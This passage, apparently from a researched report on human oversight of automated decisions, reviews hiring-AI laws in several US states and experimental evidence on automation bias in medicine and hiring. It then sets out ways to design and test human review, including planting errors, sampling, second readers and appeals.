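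Those conditions closely resemble the European guidelines on meaningful human involvement, and they give employers the same incentive to describe a rushed approval as a review. But a California employer gains less from doing so, because a recruiter's token approval might help it avoid the privacy duties until someone investigates but would not affect its liability for discrimination.

#### Illinois

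Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to tell applicants that they use AI. The act's definition of AI includes systems that produce recommendations, so these duties apply even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

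An older Illinois law on video interviews does depend on whether a human takes part in the decision. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must collect applicants' race and ethnicity data and report it to the state. An employer that has someone glance at each result could claim that it does not rely "solely" on AI. The state would then lose the data it needs to check whether the human review made any difference.

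#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act covers AI that makes an important decision or is a substantial factor in one, so it applies to many tools that only recommend. The act requires employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to offer rejected applicants an appeal with human review where that is technically feasible. This review does not exempt the employer from the act.

Governor Jared Polis asked for changes to the act when he signed it, and legislators later postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. HR Dive reported in March that it was still expected to take effect at the end of June. Employers should check the current text and effective date before relying on the 2024 version.

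## Whether human reviewers catch errors and bias

Laws that require human review mostly assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, many of them with language models. People usually do better with AI advice than without it, but they also accept a lot of bad advice. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, human review tends to make the results worse.

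### People with AI against AI alone

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). In *AutoAnalysis*, they combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages, expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. In the experiments that also recorded how the AI performed alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

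The first figure suggests that AI will help doctors make diagnoses, so it is relevant to a hospital that intends to keep them in that role. The second is more relevant to a hospital that already has good diagnostic software and wonders whether a doctor should check it.

That second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

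The same team reached a similar result by hand two years earlier, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human in the loop does. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.23.

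That average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One group of researchers got both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
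| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the software has confused two species, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling software that can tell them apart. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the figures well.

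This also weakens the case for human review of the newest systems. MAI-DxO, for example, far outscored general physicians on difficult cases, so a general physician reviewing its output would likely be less accurate than the AI, as the people reading hotel reviews were.

### Doctors who check a language model's answers

In an experiment from August 2026, reviewers improved their own answers but still did worse than the software. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and decided whether to change their own.

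The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which is far better than the hypothetical reviewer who fixed 30 errors and introduced 50. But the study's figures imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so a physician who copied all its answers would have been more accurate than the physicians were on average.

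In 48 cases the physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or about 65%. Their success depended heavily on the sources:

| CORA was wrong, and the physician thought its sources | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| Did not support its answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Supported its answer | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. Problems arose when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and since the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because CORA had already persuaded them.

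Training does not reliably keep physicians from being misled by incorrect AI advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group, and those physicians reasoned significantly less accurately than the group with error-free advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

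Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers wondered whether the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they didn't test either idea.

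GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In one, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

### Wrong marks and missing marks on medical images

Wrong advice also misleads radiologists, who have much more relevant training than someone judging hotel reviews. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists who believed they were using a new AI product but were actually seeing suggestions the researchers had chosen.

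Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
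| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mislabelled scans. These percentages probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic, since no hospital would keep software that was wrong on 30% of scans, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the study.

Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark something, because a reviewer who checks only what it has marked will not examine the places it missed. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looking at those cancers less often and for less time with AI.

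In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. The AI's advice moved 67 of these estimates across an important threshold of 25%. Of those changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

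People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people with AI comes from Swedish breast screening, where radiologists used AI software on real patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

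| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists who used AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had about 44% less reading to do. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, though it is reassuring that the number did not clearly rise. The researchers did not measure whether fewer women died, or how many were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

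The results of the trial and of the experiments with wrong suggestions can both be correct. If software gives good advice most of the time, radiologists can follow some of its mistakes and still find more cancers overall.

The trial also had no group whose scans only the AI read, so although it shows that AI helps radiologists, it doesn't show that adding radiologists improves on AI alone. Supporters of human review often cite results like this one as if they proved that it does.

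It may have helped that the AI in the Swedish system directed radiologists' time to the scans most likely to need it, as well as offering an opinion for them to accept or reject. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than others. This is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

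A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still do the work herself. In 2025, researchers reported evidence from Poland that regular use of AI may erode that ability.

Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

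A drop from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examinations. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed at the same time. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. More rushed doctors might miss more adenomas with or without AI.

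Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (June 2026). They followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
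|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after the period with the AI than before it.

This weakens the case that AI quickly damages doctors' skills, but doesn't refute it. Thirteen doctors is a small sample, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The results are also compatible with a modest loss of skill. Neither study provides much evidence about radiologists who train with AI from their first day and never learn to read a scan without it.

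### Biased advice about job applicants

Many employers present human review as their protection against biased software. Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they don't reject applicants without human review. She and her colleagues tested how well this review protects against bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 Americans online to choose candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with equally good CVs. The fifth was obviously unqualified, to identify participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

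The researchers also invented the AI's recommendations. The "moderate" bias copied preferences they had measured in real language models, and the "severe" bias always favoured the same group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, and its last column applies the four-fifths rule to the study's figures.

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did | Ratio of selection rates |
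|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

Without AI, people treated the groups alike. When the AI's advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and the ratio fell below 0.8. They resisted only severe bias, and only slightly. In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

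Some participants who rated the quality of the advice as poor still moved towards it. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious racial associations were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other effects.

The design may make people look somewhat more gullible than they are. The four good CVs were equally strong, so participants who followed the AI did not pass over a better candidate, and it is reasonable to use advice to break a tie if you have no reason to suspect it. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience and faced no consequences for choosing unfairly. Still, recruiters do face many similar CVs, and software that pushes each decision slightly in the same direction could produce a large disparity.

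### Professionals who knew that the AI might discriminate

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a similar test, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In 2023 the centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

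The applicants were real people who had already done a task. The "job applicants" had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and the "borrowers" had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

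The warning made no apparent difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Neither AI had much influence over any single choice. Even when an AI rated one applicant well above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That small influence changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. The gender gap disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI the professionals favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

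Participants with AI advice also earned no more than those without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They ignored too much of the good advice to benefit from it, while still accepting enough biased advice to discriminate.

These professionals resisted the AI much more than the Americans did, plausibly because they had other grounds for choosing. They had already stated which ages, incomes and qualifications they preferred, and each pair of applicants differed on such points. The Americans had to choose among equally good CVs, so the recommendation was often the only thing that separated the candidates. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the gap.

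### Judges who disagreed with the score on purpose

A reviewer may understand the software's output well and still depart from it. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges a score for some defendants' risk of reoffending. Unlike the participants in the hiring experiments, these judges were deciding real cases.

The risk scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

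Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less blameworthy, though this leniency is a mistake if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime. An error rate based on reoffending alone would therefore count some of the judges' deliberate choices as failures.

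### Faults that no single case reveals

The people using AI in medicine could not see some of its worst failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model made by the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could tell when a particular patient didn't have sepsis, but not how often the model missed a case.

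Bias can be just as hard to see. Researchers audited a program that chose patients for extra care and found that it used past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers calculated that measuring illness directly would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

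A nurse reviewing one Black patient's score would have had no reason to object, because the score looked plausible and she couldn't compare it with thousands of others. Finding this kind of bias requires the records of many patients and the authority to question what the program predicts, and the typical reviewer has neither.

### Why the results differ

Relative accuracy explains much of the difference between the results, but four other things matter as well.

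In most of these experiments, the reviewer has no information that the software lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts, and the physicians in the dermatology study received the same question as CORA. A reviewer in that position can only weigh the same evidence again, which people tend to do less consistently than a formula. She can't phone an applicant or notice that a patient looks much sicker than his notes suggest. The experiments are therefore a poor test of the best argument for human review, which is that someone like Catherine Taylor needs a person who can find the missing fact.

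A radiologist's average accuracy is also a poorer measure of how well she catches the software's errors when those errors are rare. Suppose software gives wrong suggestions on 30% of scans, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. At the rates they measured, a very experienced radiologist would rate about 71% of all scans correctly. If the software were wrong on only 2% of scans, she would rate almost 82% correctly. Her average would look fine, but she would still go wrong on 11 of every 20 scans with a wrong suggestion. She might do even worse, because people have less reason to stay alert when a tool is nearly always right.

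The job is also harder because cancer is rare in screening. In the Swedish trial, about eight in every 1,000 women had a cancer that was found at screening or appeared before the next screening. A radiologist looking for the few cancers that software has missed could go through hundreds of scans without seeing one.

Reviewers may also be better at resisting bad advice if they make up their own minds first. The physicians who used CORA had already written down an answer, and they kept it in about 65% of the cases where they were right and the software was wrong. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw the suggestion as they read the scan, and they did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The tasks were too different, though, to attribute the gap to the order. Good advice can evidently help in either order, since doctors in the 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* improved whether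 the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Finally, some AI advice is easier to check than others. A box on a colonoscopy screen shows the doctor where to look, and she can see within seconds whether there is a growth. To check a confidently worded paragraph that proposes a rare disease, she has to redo most of the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended cases, though nobody has tested the idea directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

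### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments involved no patient, real applicant or supervisor, which could bias the results in either direction. A radiologist who might face a lawsuit has more reason to look carefully than a volunteer does, so the experiments may understate how careful reviewers are. But the volunteers also had no backlog, no instruction to keep within 1% of the software's projection and no batch of 50 insurance claims to clear at once. The experiments probably overstate how well reviewers perform under those conditions.

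Employers also influence how reviewers understand their job. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they represented their company's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees wanted clearer instructions on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well. A recruiter who rejects a good candidate on bad advice will rarely find out, so years of practice may not make her better at spotting mistakes.

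The experiments are also short. The physicians in the dermatology study answered 16 questions each, whereas a radiologist may review the same software's output for years. She could learn its weaknesses and get much better at catching its errors, or come to trust it and stop checking it.

Laboratory studies also need questions with known answers. Mammograms work well for this because doctors can later establish whether the woman had cancer. Hiring works much less well, because nobody can observe how the rejected candidates would have done, and managers may disagree about what makes a good employee. Gaudeul and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring applicants on arithmetic, which can be measured precisely but is a skill few employers are hiring for.

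## How human review can be designed and tested

A benefits office can test its own staff to find out how many mistakes they will catch, which it can't learn from experiments on volunteers. Before the test, it has to give staff a reasonable chance of catching those mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A reviewer can do that only if an action available to her would prevent the harm, she knows when to take it, she is able to follow through, and she wants to.

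| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Case where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | Some managers in Polish employment offices forbade overrides |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and the possible remedies | Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the file |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which takes sustained attention | Uber's safety driver had to watch a car that rarely needed help |
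| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for issuing debt notices |

From 2016 to 2019, Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management cared more about volume than accuracy, according to the 2025 EDPS report.

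Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an institution that denies a reviewer power, information or the chance to concentrate can't fairly blame her for what she misses.

Good intentions are harder to ensure, because a reviewer often has another duty that conflicts with oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also watch for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both.

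The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs, since the right amount differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. An institution can therefore conclude that it meets all four and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The EDPS built on these conditions in its report and in its May 2026 checklist, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The checklist does not test legal compliance. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends it to companies.

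Under the EDPS checklist, reviewers should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. Authority to overrule single decisions is not enough when the fault lies in the system's design. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

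Each reviewer should also have a maximum workload per shift. The checklist gives no figure, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can review 84 in a seven-hour shift. Cigna's doctors would have cleared 84 claims in under two minutes.

The institution should record every override and analyse the records. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing override rates with the system's measured error rate. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewers override it in 0.1%, they catch at most one error in twenty.

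When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants the institution to look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why the system gave her more alerts than she could handle. This is good advice, but it shouldn't excuse a reviewer who had the time and information and didn't bother to look.

The checklist also calls for regularly planting errors, which it calls "anomaly injections", and measuring how well reviewers respond. This is the most useful item because it tests whether good review is happening, while the others describe the conditions for it.

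### Planting errors

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to assess 10,000 applications a year, and staff review each result before it takes effect. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors a year. The office doesn't know which results are wrong, so it can't simply count how many errors its reviewers catch.

Instead, it slips 50 invented applications with known errors into the queue, and the reviewers find 20. The best estimate of their catch rate is therefore 40%. Luck matters with so few tests, and the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The number of real errors that get past them is

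10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.40) = 120

or anywhere from about 92 to 144 across the interval. If the office planted 200 errors and the reviewers found 80, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

Some American institutions already have to run such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and how clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias, and planting errors would be an obvious way to do that testing.

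The true catch rate is probably lower than 40%, since Pistillo and colleagues caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted errors may also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them immediately, and making better ones often meant deleting information instead of adding a mistake. The benefits office should therefore plant some applications that lack a document and some that contain a wrong figure.

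Planting errors can also make reviewers better at finding errors. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for rare targets. They found 68.0% of the targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra screens with a target and gave feedback on each. In another experiment, students looked for two kinds of target but the extra screens contained only one kind, and they got no better at finding the other. An office that plants only wrong incomes may therefore train its staff to notice only wrong incomes. The office should also expect a smaller benefit than the students got, because 50 planted errors among 10,000 applications raise the share with an error only from 2% to about 2.5%.

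Planted errors can't be used to measure how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. In this example, the tool gets 9,800 applications right. If the reviewers reverse 1% of those, they create 98 errors while fixing 80. The office therefore needs a second test, in which experts re-examine a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the tool.

### What a 40% catch rate means for staffing

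Reviewing 10,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 830 hours and finds 80 errors, or more than ten hours per error. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) assumes that reviewers of American food benefits cost $40 an hour. At that rate, catching each error costs about $420, which may be worth paying if the error would have left a family without food.

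The office could add a second reviewer for every application. If she also catches 40% of errors, and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, 72 errors still get through and the staff hours double. Improving the tool so that it errs in 1% of cases would leave 60 errors with no additional staff. The figure of 60 is slightly optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did.

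Whether to use the tool at all depends on how many errors staff would make without it. If they would make 300, the tool with its imperfect reviewers is an improvement, but if they would make 100, the office should go back to working without it. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require this kind of evidence before an agency adopts a tool.

The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, an institution should not deploy it until it is fixed. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", and an error rate of 2% might be acceptable for parking permits but not for evictions. The warning is still sound, especially since the reviewers an office would rely on for constant correction miss three out of five planted errors in this example.

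At the other extreme, a tool may be so good that checking it wastes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a threshold from a simple model of checking:

error rate below which checking doesn't pay = *t* / (*h* − *r*)

Here *t* is the average time a checker needs to find an existing error, *h* is the time lost later if the error is missed, and *r* is the time needed to fix it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is about 0.85%, so a tool that errs 2% of the time is worth checking. If missing it wastes only 100 minutes, the threshold rises to about 5.6%, and the same tool is not worth checking. The model leaves out cases where checkers change a correct decision to a wrong one. Measuring harm in minutes also works much better for a wrong figure in a report than for a family losing its home.

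### When there are too many cases to review

Institutions often object that they handle too many cases for a person to review each one, and sometimes they are right. American states don't have enough staff to double-check every detail of every food benefits case. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic uses software to monitor its own AI agents, and that people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records the software flags each week.

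This objection shows that reviewing every decision costs too much, but not that the decisions are safe without review. The benefits office has several cheaper options, and each leaves different errors uncorrected.

| Design | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | About 830 hours | The 120 errors that reviewers overlook |
| Review of uncertain cases | Fewer hours, plus a reliable measure of uncertainty | Errors the tool makes confidently |
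| Second reader for every case | Another 830 hours | Errors that both readers overlook |
| Checking a 10% sample afterwards | About 80 hours | Almost all errors in the other 90% |
| Audit before use | Experts' time, and cases with known answers | Problems that appear only later |
| Appeals | Time for each appeal, and effort by the applicant | People who don't appeal, and harm before the reversal |

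#### Uncertain cases only

Suppose the office sends its staff only the 1,000 applications where the tool's output is least certain, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. Errors now make up 12% of what reviewers see. If they spend 20 minutes on each application and catch 70% of the errors, they find 84 in about 330 hours, slightly more than before in less than half the time. The other 80 errors are among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews. In Europe, those decisions would probably also count as solely automated, so the office would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

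This design depends on a tool that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The EDPS warns that many systems have no way to hand a doubtful case to a person. A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two AI systems with almost the same accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability.

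Chohlas-Wood simulated a related choice for American food benefits, where reviewers check caseworkers' decisions for mistakes. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The simulated rate started at or above 6% in 26 states and Washington, D.C. Checking only the specific problems that an AI had flagged brought 19 of these 27 jurisdictions below 6%. Checking the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest brought 25 below 6%, and combining the two methods brought 26. Where risk ranking alone and the combination both brought the rate below 6%, risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much.

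The simulation did not test a real flagging tool. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag would take half as long as an ordinary check and succeed more often, and these assumptions account for part of the saving. The AI can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

#### Second readers

The EDPS recommends that two people independently check decisions with serious effects. The second person can review the first's decision, or both can work in parallel without seeing each other's answers, so that neither influences the other.

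Two readers may each try less hard because they rely on the other. In an experiment described in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people monitored an automated chemical plant, and pairs together checked no more of its decisions than people working alone. If sharing the job cut the proportion of errors each benefits reviewer caught from 40% to 23%, the pair would find about as many errors as one reviewer working alone. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive and suggest it may be too expensive in practice.

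#### Samples and audits

Checking a sample of decisions is useful for measuring the error rate but leaves most errors uncorrected. Careful experts who re-examined 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions would find about 20 errors and could estimate the error rate at between 1.3% and 3.1%, but about 180 other applicants would still have the wrong decision. A higher error rate in a small group could also go unnoticed. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority for whom the tool errs three times as often, the sample would include about 50 of them, with only three errors among them. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer checking where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low.

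An audit before use can prevent errors, but proving that a tool is good enough to run unchecked takes many cases. Lijo calculates that 352 audited cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The result applies only to the kind of case and the version of the tool that were audited. AI agents can take many different sequences of actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test before use can cover all their possible failures. The EDPS wants institutions to reassess their human oversight whenever they update the system, since a change can make reviewers' training obsolete.

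#### Appeals

Appeals take the least staff time because the office reviews a decision again only when someone complains. They also bring in facts that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had. But if the people affected by the 120 remaining errors appealed at the 5% rate Cigna expected for its denials, the office would learn of six of those errors. People the tool had wrongly approved would have no reason to appeal.

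Even a few appeals can reveal a wider fault. DLA Piper advises organisations to treat repeated successful appeals as a reason to fix the system as well as the individual decisions. If the six successful appeals all involved seasonal workers, the office could correct the rule and search its records for other seasonal workers it had refused. It would have to reopen those cases itself, because those workers might not know anything had gone wrong.
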